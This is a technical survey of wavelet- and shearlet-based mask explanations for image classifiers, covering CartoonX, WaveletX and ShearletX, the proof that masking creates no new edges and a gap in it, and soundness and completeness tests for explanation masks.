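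In a two-dimensional image, the contrasts are horizontal, vertical or diagonal. A 256 × 256 pixel image analysed at five sizes has 65,472 contrasts and 64 local averages, which together equal the number of pixels. Most of the fine-scale contrasts with large values are at edges and in textures.

A wavelet mask multiplies each coefficient by a value from 0 to 1. A pixel mask over a black fill can draw a dark line across a uniform sky. A wavelet mask can't, because the contrasts inside the sky are zero and stay zero when multiplied. In the row of four pixels, the first two remain equal whatever values the mask takes. The contrasts in a real sky are small rather than zero, but the mask can't amplify them.

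Wavelets are about as long as they are wide, so it takes many of them to describe a long edge. Shearlets are elongated patterns that fit edges better. In an image with sides of length 1, a shearlet of width a is about √a long. A shearlet of width 1/64 is therefore about 1/8 long, and an edge across the whole image takes about 8 shearlets but about 64 wavelets of the same width. Shearing slides the rows of the pattern sideways by different amounts, which tilts it in different directions.

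The drawback of shearlets is their redundancy. The transform that Kolek and colleagues use returns 49 coefficients for every pixel in each colour channel, so a mask shared by the three channels has about 3.2 million values for a 256 × 256 image. Other remedies reduce the number of free values to prevent artifacts, but ShearletX has 49 times as many as a full-resolution pixel mask. Any protection it offers must therefore come from the shearlet patterns.

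### The three objectives

CartoonX looks for a small set of wavelets that keeps the network's output nearly unchanged. Let h be the photograph's wavelet coefficients, v random noise and W⁻¹ the inverse transform, which turns coefficients back into an image. With P for the probability of the predicted class, the mask m minimises

average of [P(x) − P(W⁻¹(m·h + (1 − m)·v))]² + λ·Σᵢ mᵢ

The first term measures how much the probability changes when noise replaces the removed coefficients. At each wavelet size, the noise has the same mean and spread as the photograph's coefficients. The second term penalises the number of patterns kept rather than the number of pixels. Kolek and colleagues tried three other measures of change in the output, which had no significant effect on the explanations. Replacing the noise with zeros made the explanations much less meaningful.

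The size penalty is strong. In the experiments, keeping every coefficient adds between 20 and 80 to the objective, while the first term is at most 1. A mask that keeps nothing therefore has an objective of at most 1. To improve on that, a mask must have an average value below 5% at the weakest penalty and below 1.25% at the strongest.

After 2,000 steps, CartoonX multiplies the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the photograph by the mask and displays the resulting image. Sharp details are supposed to matter to the classifier, and blurred areas are supposed not to matter. In a picture of a basketball player, the crowd was blurred but the player and the basket stayed sharp. Pixel masks from the same framework looked rougher and more jittery, as Kolek and colleagues also reported in their work on the rate-distortion framework.

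The blurred areas remain because they add so little to the size penalty. A wavelet at the coarsest of five sizes covers about 32 × 32 pixels, but keeping it adds no more to the penalty than keeping one that covers 2 × 2. WaveletX removes the leftover blur with a spatial penalty. It maximises

average of P(W⁻¹(m·h + (1 − m)·v)) − λ₁·Σᵢ mᵢ − λ₂·Σ|W⁻¹(m·h)|

The last sum runs over the pixels of the displayed explanation, so every pixel that isn't black adds to it. ShearletX uses the same objective, with shearlets in place of wavelets. Kolek and colleagues describe CartoonX as WaveletX with λ₂ = 0, although the 2021 version of CartoonX preserves the class probability instead of maximising it.

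They set λ₁ to 1 for both methods and λ₂ to 10 for WaveletX and 2 for ShearletX. The sums are presumably averages in practice, because otherwise keeping a single coefficient would add a penalty of 1, the most the probability could gain. With averages, a grey area of 64 × 64 pixels and brightness 0.5 needs only about four coarse coefficients, which add 0.00006 to the size penalty. The same area adds 10 × 4,096 × 0.5 / 65,536 = 0.31 to WaveletX's spatial penalty, so the area stays only if the classifier needs it.

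This penalty depends on brightness, so a white wall adds to it and a black wall doesn't, even if neither affects the classifier's output.

With these objectives, ShearletX separated a harp from the child playing it, whereas a smooth pixel mask marked the general area of both. Kolek and colleagues conclude that the classifier can recognise the harp without a player. ShearletX can also distort colours that don't matter to the classifier. It kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, which suggests the classifier used those colours.

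### Why masking should not create edges

Kolek and colleagues proved that masking shearlet coefficients creates no new edges in a continuous image, meaning one with unlimited resolution. They describe edges by the wavefront set, which contains every combination of place and direction in which the image is not smooth. If x̂ is the masked image, the theorem states that

WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x)

The proof relies on how coefficients shrink as shearlets get finer. Along an edge they shrink slowly, because even a very fine shearlet detects the jump in brightness. Where the image is smooth, they shrink faster than any power of the shearlet's width. The argument then has four steps:

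1. Choose a place and direction in which the original has no edge.
2. For every power N, the nearby coefficients are at most a constant times aᴺ as the width a approaches zero.
3. The mask values lie between 0 and 1, so the masked coefficients obey the same limits.
4. Coefficients that shrink this fast imply a smooth image, so the masked image has no edge there either.

A similar theorem covers WaveletX, with a different measure of smoothness. As printed, it is too broad, because it applies to any orthonormal basis of wavelets with limited extent, and Haar wavelets, which meet that condition, are a counterexample. Suppose an image's brightness rises steadily from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. If a mask keeps only the average and the coarsest contrast, the left half becomes 0.25 and the right half 0.75, with a sharp edge in the middle. Small coefficients guarantee a smooth image only if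 the wavelets are smooth enough. CartoonX uses smoother wavelets, and Kolek and colleagues noticed that Haar wavelets produced explanations made of large squares.

### A gap in the shearlet proof

The fourth step assumes that the masked coefficients are the coefficients of the masked image. This is true for an orthonormal wavelet basis, where every set of coefficients belongs to exactly one image, but generally false for a redundant transform.

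A toy transform shows the difference. It describes two pixels, a and b, by the three coefficients a, b and a − b. A uniform pair of pixels with brightness 1 has the coefficients (1, 1, 0). Masking the second coefficient sets it to 0, which leaves (1, 0, 0). No pair of pixels has these coefficients, because a = 1 and b = 0 would give a − b = 1. The least-squares fit is a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, which has the coefficients (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The third coefficient, the contrast, was 0 before masking and is now 1/3, but the proof relies on the assumption that this can't happen.

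Localisation of the shearlets could probably repair this step. A pattern's coefficient in the masked image is a weighted sum of all the masked coefficients, and the weights depend on how much the patterns overlap. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) calls a system of patterns intrinsically localised if the overlap between patterns i and l is at most

c / (1 + |i − l|)ᴸ

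for constants c > 0 and L > 1. Wavelets have this property and shearlets have an analogous one, with a distance that takes account of size, place and direction. A coefficient can then pick up substantial contributions only from similar patterns nearby. If all of those shrink quickly, their weighted sum should too.

Inverting the transform also requires the inverse of the table of overlaps to be localised. Grohs and Vigogna (2014), in *Intrinsic Localization of Anisotropic Frames II*, proved this kind of decay for a family that includes wavelets and shearlets. *Analysis vs. synthesis sparsity for α-shearlets* (2017) notes that in a general redundant system, an image built from few patterns can still have many large coefficients. Localised systems avoid this problem, but localisation is much harder to prove for shearlets than for wavelets.

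An older proof, in *Continuous Shearlet Frames and Resolution of the Wavefront Set* (Grohs, 2009), offers a more direct repair. It shows that an image is smooth if its shearlet coefficients shrink quickly. The proof rebuilds the image from its coefficients and bounds the contributions of three groups of shearlets. Distant shearlets and those in other directions contribute little because of their shape, and those at the chosen place and direction contribute little because their coefficients shrink quickly. The only property of the coefficients that these bounds use is their size, which a mask can't increase, so the proof appears to work for masked coefficients as well.

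The repaired theorem would be somewhat weaker for the shearlets used in practice. A shearlet of limited extent can cancel only finitely many orders of smooth variation, so we can confirm smoothness from its coefficients only up to a finite order. Grohs's estimates for such shearlets also lose about 3.5 orders of smoothness between the original image and the reconstruction. A sufficiently smooth area would still not gain a jump in brightness, but it could become less smooth.

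### What changes in a digital image

Even a complete proof would not rule out visible edges in a digital photograph. The theorem concerns infinitely fine patterns, whereas a digital image has a finest size, and a steep change between two neighbouring pixels already looks like an edge. The row of four pixels, with its single edge between pixels 3 and 4, shows what can happen:

| Coefficient removed | Resulting row | Edges |
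|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | between 3 and 4 |
| Coarse contrast | 0.6, 0.6, 1, 0.2 | between 2 and 3, and between 3 and 4 |
| Fine contrast, right pair | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | between 2 and 3 |

The new edges appear because several patterns overlap the original edge and cancel each other out beside it, so removing one leaves the cancellation incomplete. Smoother wavelets soften the effect but don't eliminate it. In a photograph, such edges should be most common near real ones, so a sharp mark in the sky, far from any object, is still unlikely.

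A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers the displayed explanation, while the search scores images in which noise replaces the removed coefficients. Suppose an image contains a uniform sky, where the contrasts are zero, and a mask keeps those along a barn-shaped outline but removes the ones around it. The classifier then receives a smooth outline against noise. The noise changes with every draw, but the outline stays in place and could raise the class probability. The outline is invisible in the displayed explanation because the contrasts that form it are zero.

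The size penalty discourages such a mask but doesn't rule it out. One check is to classify the displayed explanation without noise. If the class probability stays high, the prediction doesn't depend on a hidden outline.

### Counting new edges

To test the theorem on digital images, Kolek and colleagues used their hallucination score, the ratio of new edge pixels to original ones. If each edge in the row of four pixels counts as one edge pixel, removing either coefficient gives a score of 1/1 = 1. Removing the fine contrast only moves the edge by one pixel, but the moved edge still counts as new.

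The score also depends on how many edges the original photograph has. If a mask adds a shape with 200 edge pixels, the score is 0.2 for a photograph with 1,000 edge pixels and 0.02 for one with 10,000. A low score therefore means that the mask added few edges compared with the number in the original, but those edges might still form a recognisable object.

Kolek and colleagues tested three other kinds of mask on the same 500 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet18 as the classifier. Unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high scores on these photographs. The smooth pixel masks of Fong and colleagues, with an area of 20%, had scores very close to zero. WaveletX and ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, with ShearletX slightly better than WaveletX. Even their worst scores were far below the worst for unconstrained pixel masks. The results were similar with MobilenetV3Small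 as the classifier, and for smooth masks with areas of 5% and 10%.

The gap between unconstrained pixel masks and both WaveletX and ShearletX is good evidence that masking wavelets or shearlets instead of pixels prevents most drawn-in edges. The small difference between ShearletX and WaveletX is less informative, because the edge detector is also based on shearlets. Kolek and colleagues chose this detector because it found edges more reliably than a standard one, but it may also suit the kind of edges that ShearletX preserves.

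Some artifacts don't affect the score because they don't create an edge. An explanation could turn a green frog grey, for example, or add gradual shading that resembles a rounded object. Smooth masks score near zero partly for this reason, since their borders are too gradual for an edge detector. Faint patterns can also go unnoticed, and in a linear model they work on wavelet coefficients just as they do on pixels.

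A mask can also mislead by keeping the wrong selection of real edges. MobileNetV3-Small classified a photograph of a dog on a leopard-print chair as an Egyptian cat. The CartoonX explanation joined the dog's head to parts of the chair that formed a cat's body and legs. The classifier labelled another photograph, of a man holding a dog the way people hold babies, as "diaper", and the explanation looked like a man holding a baby. ShearletX similarly revealed a crab among clothes hangers.

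Kolek and colleagues present the cat and the baby as clues to the classifier's mistakes. This is plausible because the classifier had assigned those labels to the whole photographs. But a search can also assemble a cat from unrelated edges because the combination scores well. The hallucination score can't distinguish these cases, since the edges may come from the photograph in both.

### Conciseness and preciseness

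An explanation could avoid new edges by keeping the entire photograph. Kolek and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the conciseness-preciseness (CP) score:

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

Both quantities are relative to the original photograph. If an explanation keeps 90% of the class probability and 15% of the information, its score is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6.

They measure information in three ways. The first adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, or of the pixels for a pixel mask. The second adds up the explanation's pixel values, whichever method produced it. The third uses entropy to estimate how many coefficients the image's energy is spread over. For example, if the energy is spread equally over four coefficients and a mask keeps two of them, the retained information is 2/4 = 0.5.

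ShearletX had higher average CP scores than smooth pixel masks and WaveletX on all three measures. This supports the claim that ShearletX can leave out irrelevant details within the area a smooth mask marks. If Kolek and colleagues classified the explanations without noise, as their description suggests, the scores are also some evidence against hidden outlines.

One weakness of the comparison is that ShearletX directly minimises the brightness of its explanation, which one of the measures uses as the retained information, while a smooth mask has to fill its fixed area. The ratio can also favour an explanation that barely works. One that keeps only 10% of the probability and 1% of the information scores 10, more than the 6 in the earlier example.

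The entropy measure can rise when a mask removes most of the image. Suppose one coefficient holds 97% of the energy and three others hold 1% each. The energy is spread over about 1.2 coefficients by this measure. Removing the largest leaves three equal coefficients and raises the measure to 3, so the "retained" information is about 2.5 times the original.

A high CP score doesn't rule out artifacts either. Unconstrained pixel masks scored highest on the entropy measure, because an artifact can preserve the class probability while keeping very little of the photograph. The score is only useful together with a separate test for artifacts.

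A smaller test on 50 photographs, which used a different fill, gives some support. Kolek and colleagues ranked pixels by their brightness in the ShearletX explanation and filled the missing pixels with blurred values, without any noise. This ranking gave better insertion curves than Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop on two of three classifiers. Its deletion curves were competitive but not the best.

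The main practical disadvantage of ShearletX is its speed. These are the times for one explanation of MobilenetV3Small:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| ShearletX | 54.26 s |
| Smooth pixel mask | 11.61 s |
| WaveletX | 7.99 s |
| LIME | 5.22 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 s |

ShearletX takes almost seven times as long as WaveletX because its mask is larger and its transform requires more computation. Kolek and colleagues suggest speeding it up with a less redundant set of shearlets, or with a neural network that produces a good starting mask.

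### Later wavelet-based explanations

*An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) applies CartoonX to a medical classifier, and *RW-Net* (2025) draws on its objective for a network that classifies 3D point clouds. Other methods keep the wavelets but avoid the main cause of artifacts by not optimising a mask.

*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) introduced WCAM, which perturbs regions of the wavelet transform and measures the effect on the prediction. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WAM, which instead computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient. WAM averages these gradients at several points between a baseline and the original coefficients. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the classifier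 EfficientNet, WAM had an insertion score of 0.447 and a deletion score of 0.049, compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM.

WAM also shows which pattern sizes matter most to a network. Kasmi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine patterns than ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples did. A smooth mask is therefore likely to miss more of what an ordinary network uses than of what a robust one uses.

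*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, November 2026) introduced WaFR for very large images. WaFR removes a region by replacing it with the average colours of square blocks, which discards fine Haar contrasts but keeps the coarse content. It first removes large squares and divides those whose removal changes the class score most into smaller ones. It then estimates the importance of the remaining areas from 127 random masks, using Haar patterns to describe the importance map rather than the image.

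On microscope slides with more than a billion pixels, WaFR needed a median of 176 classifier runs. It ranked tumour patches above normal ones 94.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the next best method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Danese and colleagues warn that the search can miss evidence that appears in several places, because removing one copy may barely change the score.

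These methods rely mainly on measures such as insertion, deletion and localisation, and the hallucination score doesn't seem to have become a standard test. *CHEM* (2025) presents a related measure for networks that produce images, such as those that remove noise or blur. It estimates hallucinations separately for different wavelet or shearlet patterns, then averages the results with a cap so that no single texture dominates. A similar measure for explanation masks could detect changes in shading and texture that an edge count misses, but it would have to distinguish these changes from the patterns the mask is meant to remove.

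## Testing a method with the wrong label

The hallucination score counts new edges whether or not they affect the classifier. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues proposed a test that needs no definition of what looks unnatural. They run an explanation method on labels to which the network gives little or no probability. If the method finds convincing masks for these labels too, its mask for the predicted label proves little.

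They question the usual inference from a preservation mask, which is that if a network sees only the kept pixels and gives the same answer as before, those pixels caused the answer. The positions of the removed pixels can also carry a signal, which a search can exploit for other labels as well. They therefore compare masks to proofs in logic. A proof system should be complete, meaning it can prove every true statement, and sound, meaning it can't prove a false one. Most evaluations of masks had tested only completeness, although the false-class test for FGVis was an early check of soundness.

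### Completeness and soundness

The statement to be proved is that the network assigns a certain label to an image. Its degree of truth is P, the label's probability on the whole image. The strength of the proof is A, the label's insertion score, which Gupta and colleagues compute by adding pixels to a grey image instead of a blurred one. The two scores are

completeness = min(1, max(A, ε₁) / P)

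soundness = min(1, max(P, ε₂) / A)

If P is 0.8 and A is 0.6, completeness is 0.75 and soundness is 1. If P is 0.1 and A is 0.4, completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.25. An ideal method would have A equal to P for every label, so a mask that raises A above P for any label counts as a failure.

The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂, normally 0.01 and 0.001, keep negligible probabilities from dominating the result. If P is 0.00001 and A is 0.0005, soundness would be 0.02 without a threshold but is 1 with it. An image's score is its lowest over all labels, and a method's score is the average over images.

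The insertion curve is computed with each pixel either fully shown or fully hidden. A mask that works only through half-transparent pixels, like the faint pattern on the tabby cat, would probably lose its effect, so this test could fail to detect it.

### A desk and a desktop computer

For one ImageNet photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Gupta and colleagues computed masks for both labels with their own method, which fills the removed area with random photographs, at two strengths of the smoothness penalty (TV). They also used the mask network of Phang and colleagues. The last two columns show the lower score of the two labels:

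| Mask | Insertion score, "desk" | Insertion score, "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker TV (0.001) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Stronger TV (0.01) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

(The scores come from unrounded values, so 0.13 / 0.15 gives 0.87 instead of 0.89.)

The mask with weaker TV is the best of the three on completeness. But it more than doubles the probability of "desktop computer", while the mask with stronger TV barely raises it.

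The increase to 0.29 could come from hiding the desk, without any artifact. If a mask removed all the evidence for "desk" and left the other raw scores unchanged, the probability of "desktop computer" would rise to 0.13 / (1 − 0.67) = 0.39. Soundness measures exaggeration, whether the mask creates false evidence or hides evidence for another label.

### A frog mask on a photograph of a bird

Two examples from CIFAR-10 are harder to explain by the mask hiding a rival class. The network classified photographs of a ship and a bird correctly, each with a probability of at least 0.99. It gave a probability of at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and to "frog" for the bird. Masks computed for these wrong labels had insertion scores of about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog". The masks contained visible artifacts, even though the search had used TV regularisation.

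The 0.71 is an average over the whole insertion curve, which ends at the original photograph, where "frog" has almost no probability. Since no probability can exceed 1, "frog" must have been above 0.5 for at least 42% of the curve. The correct label "bird" scored about 0.90 with its own mask, so the method produced strong proofs of both labels.

Such cases were common in a CIFAR-10 test that raised ε₂ to 0.1 and used only the part of the curve with 20% to 60% of the pixels visible. The lowest possible soundness score in this test is 0.10, because A can't exceed 1. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.10 without TV, 0.11 with a TV weight of 0.01, and 0.19 with a weight of 0.1. So for nearly every image, the search without TV could find a wrong label and a mask that made the network almost certain of it. The largest TV weight reduced completeness from 0.99 to 0.80 and still left soundness low.

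### Results on larger photographs

The main comparison used a ResNet50 and 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. By default, Gupta and colleagues optimise a mask of 56 × 56 values, enlarge it fourfold and use a TV weight of 0.01.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Without upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Weaker TV (0.001) | 0.87 | 0.65 |
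| Grey fill | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Both the coarse mask and the stronger TV regularisation greatly improve soundness and reduce completeness by only 0.02 to 0.03. Researchers had justified these restrictions on the grounds that they make masks look more natural. The soundness scores provide a reason to use them that doesn't depend on human judgement.

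A random ranking scores 0.69 for soundness, so iGOS++ is hardly better than chance on this measure, and Fong and Vedaldi's method is worse. That last result needs some caution because the experiment used a popular reimplementation with minor deviations from the original. If it also used the deletion game, which Fong and Vedaldi preferred, the test suits it badly, because the label already has almost no probability for deletion to reduce.

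On the full ImageNet with a ResNet-18, Gupta and colleagues varied the two restrictions separately. This test covers only the predicted label and the runner-up, with ε₂ = 0.1:

| Restriction | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Upsampling only | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| TV only | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

TV contributes more than upsampling. Completeness also falls much more than on Imagenette, so their conclusion that the restrictions reduce it only slightly doesn't hold in every case.

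### Why fewer possible masks help

A linear example shows that the benefit doesn't depend on images. Suppose a classifier adds up the contributions of 1,000 features and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. For one input, 600 features contribute +1 and 400 contribute −1, so the total is 200. A mask keeps 300 features and sets the rest to zero.

If the mask can keep any 300 features, it can support either answer, because keeping only positive features gives +300 and keeping only negative ones gives −300. If the features are shuffled and the mask must keep an unbroken interval of 300, that interval will contain about 180 positive and 120 negative features, for a total of about 60. A particular interval has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of a negative total, and there are only 701 intervals of this length, so the chance that any of them supports the wrong answer is below 1%. Short intervals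 don't give this protection, since at a length of 30, about 90 of the 971 intervals would support the wrong answer.

Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. An interval has at most two jumps between kept and removed, so requiring one amounts to a limit on TV. Let d be the number of features and γ the margin, a lower bound on the score in favour of the correct label when the input and the weights both have length 1. After random shuffling, each of these statements holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

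- Some interval of length L₁ supports the correct label, if L₁ is at least a constant times (1/γ²)·log(1/δ).
- No interval of length L₂ supports the wrong label, if L₂ is at least a constant times (1/γ²)·log(d/δ).

The proof treats an interval of a shuffled list as a random sample of the contributions. Their average favours the correct label and no single contribution is very large, so the chance that a sample of length L has the wrong sign shrinks exponentially with γ²L. Completeness needs this bound for only one interval, while soundness requires adding up the chances for all intervals. There are fewer than d² intervals, so the exponential decrease easily outweighs their number. This step fails for arbitrary sets of features because the number of such sets also grows exponentially with L.

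At the length for which the theorem guarantees soundness, every interval supports the correct label, so the position of the chosen interval doesn't show which features matter. The masks are sound because they are large and inflexible, and a method could satisfy the theorem without locating the important features. Shuffling also removes the clusters found in photographs, where a smooth mask can keep one compact region that happens to resemble another class.

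### One mask for every label

Phang and colleagues' method matches the best soundness on Imagenette, but Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating". The mask network doesn't receive a label, so it returns the same mask whichever label is being tested. A mask that preserves the evidence for a bird will rarely make the classifier predict "frog", so the method scores well on soundness without searching for a mask that supports "frog".

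When they used their own masks in the same way, soundness rose sharply and completeness didn't fall. Completeness doesn't detect the trick because of the threshold ε₁. A label with a probability below 0.01 automatically has a completeness of 1, and in many photographs only the predicted label is above that level.

To detect the loophole, they take the photographs in which the second most likely label has a probability of at least 0.01, and compute the lowest completeness among all labels except the predicted one. Suppose a network gives "elephant" a probability of 0.90 and "zebra" 0.08. If the single mask keeps only the elephant and the insertion score for "zebra" is 0.01, the completeness for "zebra" is about 0.13. Phang and colleagues' masks and the reused masks both did badly on this measure. In photographs with both animals, Phang and colleagues' single mask contained both, while the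 label-specific search produced a separate mask for each.

Soundness itself can also be too low for such photographs. If the network gives "zebra" 0.02 because the elephant dominates, a mask that accurately uncovers the zebra might have an insertion score of 0.6. Its soundness would then be 0.03, although the photograph does contain a zebra. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to extend soundness to several correct labels.

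There is also a serious argument for using one mask for all labels. Jethani and colleagues proved in 2023 that an explanation computed for the true label can predict that label better than the complete input does, because it can leave out contrary evidence. An explanation that doesn't depend on a label can't do this on average. In their experiments with heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries, several label-specific methods produced explanations that predicted the true label better than the complete input did. When the methods explained the predicted label instead, as is normal in practice, label-independent methods did best on the recordings and photographs, and label-specific methods did best on the discharge summaries.

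Both positions object to masks that make a label look too likely, so they are closer than the word "cheating" suggests. A single mask is a reasonable way to show what supports the network's prediction as a whole, but a poor way to show what supports the label "zebra".

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, recommend comparing label-specific and label-independent methods separately. They made label-specific methods label-independent by averaging their maps over all classes of a breast MRI classifier. Grad-CAM's insertion score then fell from 0.637 to 0.528, close to the 0.505 of a random ranking, so much of its advantage had come from being given the class to explain.

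### Scores that artifacts can improve

Insertion and deletion scores normally use only the predicted label. An artifact that raises the label's probability improves the insertion score, and one that lowers it improves the deletion score. Neither score penalises a method for what the same search could do with another label. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) bases its proposed framework on a related criticism, that these scores don't test whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one.

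The saliency metric gives the classifier only the rectangle around the marked pixels, not the masked image, so it can't detect an artifact inside that rectangle.

Gupta and colleagues' results on Imagenette show the consequences. Higher is better for soundness and insertion, and lower is better for the other two:

| Setting | Soundness | Insertion | Deletion | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
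| Default | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Weaker TV | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| Without upsampling | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 | −1.18 |
| Random ranking | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Blob at the image centre | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 | −0.97 |

All three common metrics give better scores to the settings that make false proofs easier, so a researcher who tuned a method on them would remove the safeguards. The blob, which depends on neither the photograph nor the network, scores the same as the default on insertion and better on the saliency metric, probably because most objects are near the centre. When the test images were corner crops, the blob's saliency metric worsened to 0.46.

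The pattern is less uniform on ImageNet. Removing TV raised the insertion score from 0.67 to 0.92, but worsened the deletion score from 0.13 to 0.21 and the saliency metric from 0.15 to 0.32. Insertion is the metric that most consistently favours weakly constrained preservation masks.

Zhang and McMillan's nested masks, optimised directly for insertion, are the extreme case. On ResNet50 they reached an insertion score of 0.849, while no established method in the comparison exceeded 0.566. Their deletion score was the worst, at 0.207, so reporting both scores would have raised suspicion. For masks optimised for deletion, the warning sign is a poor insertion score, as the comparison of Fong and Vedaldi's method with RISE showed. A method that optimises both scores, such as iGOS++, could escape this check.

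### The fill used in the test

Insertion and deletion results also depend on what replaces the pixels during the test. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, warn that a network may mistake a blanked area for an additional object. They take an adversarial version of the photograph, in which every pixel differs only slightly, and switch pixels between the two versions in order of importance. Across 16 methods and 15 combinations of data set and network, this gave more consistent rankings, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first. However, the test is itself built from gradients, so it may well favour gradient-based maps. It also makes the test images more realistic but doesn't check whether a method could support a wrong label as well.

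In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing patches. When they replaced patches with an extreme black value, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.355 and the six label-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly distinguishable from chance. When they blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention computation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. The two best methods also changed order depending on the fill, but by margins well within the uncertainty. The study tested only one classifier, which had 57% accuracy, and did not test optimised masks.

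Insertion and deletion are still standard metrics. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both but calls such metrics imperfect because they give the model inputs unlike any it has seen. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* uses them as its evidence of faithfulness. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, notes that insertion, deletion and retraining tests usually produce different rankings.

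### Checking the network's internal route

The first of Zhang and McMillan's two additional tests is the black-image test from FGVis, which they ran with 999 wrong classes. The fill is the average colour, so a mask can draw black shapes on grey. Their unconstrained search succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the classes, depending on the network.

The second switches off the channels that support the original prediction. It has three steps:

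1. Show the network the original photograph and switch off internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most.
2. Stop when the probability has fallen to half its original value.
3. Recompute the insertion score with these channels off, and divide it by the ordinary insertion score.

On ResNet50, the ratio was 0.82 for the unconstrained search and between 0.38 and 0.46 for the other methods in the main comparison. On VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels left every method's ratio at about 0.99 or higher, so the choice of channels matters. A blurred fill didn't solve the problem, because the unconstrained search's lead in insertion score was larger with blur than with a constant fill.

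Their remedy, ClipGrad, resembles the FGVis filter. Its strictest version blocks a gradient only if it would move a neuron's activation further from its value on the original photograph. An activation that has overshot this value can therefore still return to it, which the FGVis filter prevents. With this version, the success rate on black images fell to at most 0.1%, and ResNet50's ratio fell to 0.42. The insertion score dropped to 0.590, still above that of every established method tested.

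A single test isn't enough. On VGG16, one weaker version had a ratio of 0.42, close to that of ordinary methods, but produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. The channel test also has no natural pass mark, and a similar test for transformers, which removes image patches instead of channels, didn't distinguish the unconstrained search from two established methods.

### Training a classifier against false explanations

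Another approach makes soundness part of the classifier's design. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a classifier called Arthur receives only a selected part of each input. One selector, Merlin, chooses features that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, Morgana, chooses features that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur is not given the selector's identity and may answer "don't know". Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class with Merlin's features, and soundness is the probability that Morgana's features don't lead it to a wrong class. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this framework.

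Average scores can be good even when the features are uninformative. Suppose 100 cat photographs each contain a different small mark, and one of 100 dog photographs contains all of the marks. Each mark appears in one cat photograph and one dog photograph, so it gives no information about the class. But Merlin can use the marks to identify every cat, while Morgana can fool Arthur with only one dog. The theory therefore includes a separate quantity for how unevenly such features cluster. Its guarantees apply to classifiers designed for the game and don't help explain an ordinary classifier already in use.

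## Faults of the explanation or facts about the network

A mask that makes a network predict "frog" for a photograph of a bird is a bad explanation of why the network originally predicted "bird". But it accurately shows how the network responds to the masked photograph. Researchers disagree about which of these facts matters more, and so about what "artifact" should mean.

### Response, presence and cause

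Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts "explain part of the network behavior", but they want to describe the network under normal operating conditions. This fits their definition of an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to inputs. They measure a rule by its average error over a distribution of inputs, so its quality depends on the distribution. For example, the rule "sharp marks in the sky stop the network from recognising the pole" may predict responses to masked images well, but it doesn't help with ordinary photographs, which have no such marks.

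Kolek and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that invented edges can activate a class label, which is all the search optimises for, but "do not actually explain the prediction". Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, give the word "artifact" no meaning in their framework, which relies only on the network and the data. They warn that what a person would call an artifact may be relevant to the network's decision.

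These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "this pattern explains the prediction" combines three separate claims:

- Response: the network's output changes when the pattern appears.
- Presence: the pattern is in the original image.
- Cause: the pattern led to the network's prediction for that image.

Running the network on the masked image is enough to check whether it responds to a pattern. Checking whether the pattern is present in the original image requires comparing the two images, and checking whether it caused the network's output on the original requires changing the pattern there while leaving everything else alone.

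A pattern can meet the response and presence criteria without being the cause of the prediction. Suppose a network's score for "barn" is the larger of two numbers, 5 for the roof and 4 for the silo. A mask that keeps only the silo gets a score of 4, which may be enough for the label "barn". But deleting the silo from the photograph leaves the score at 5, so the silo made no difference to the prediction.

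The table applies the three claims to patterns from earlier sections:

| Pattern | Response | Presence | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on the cat | yes | no | no |
| Marks in the sky | yes | no | no |
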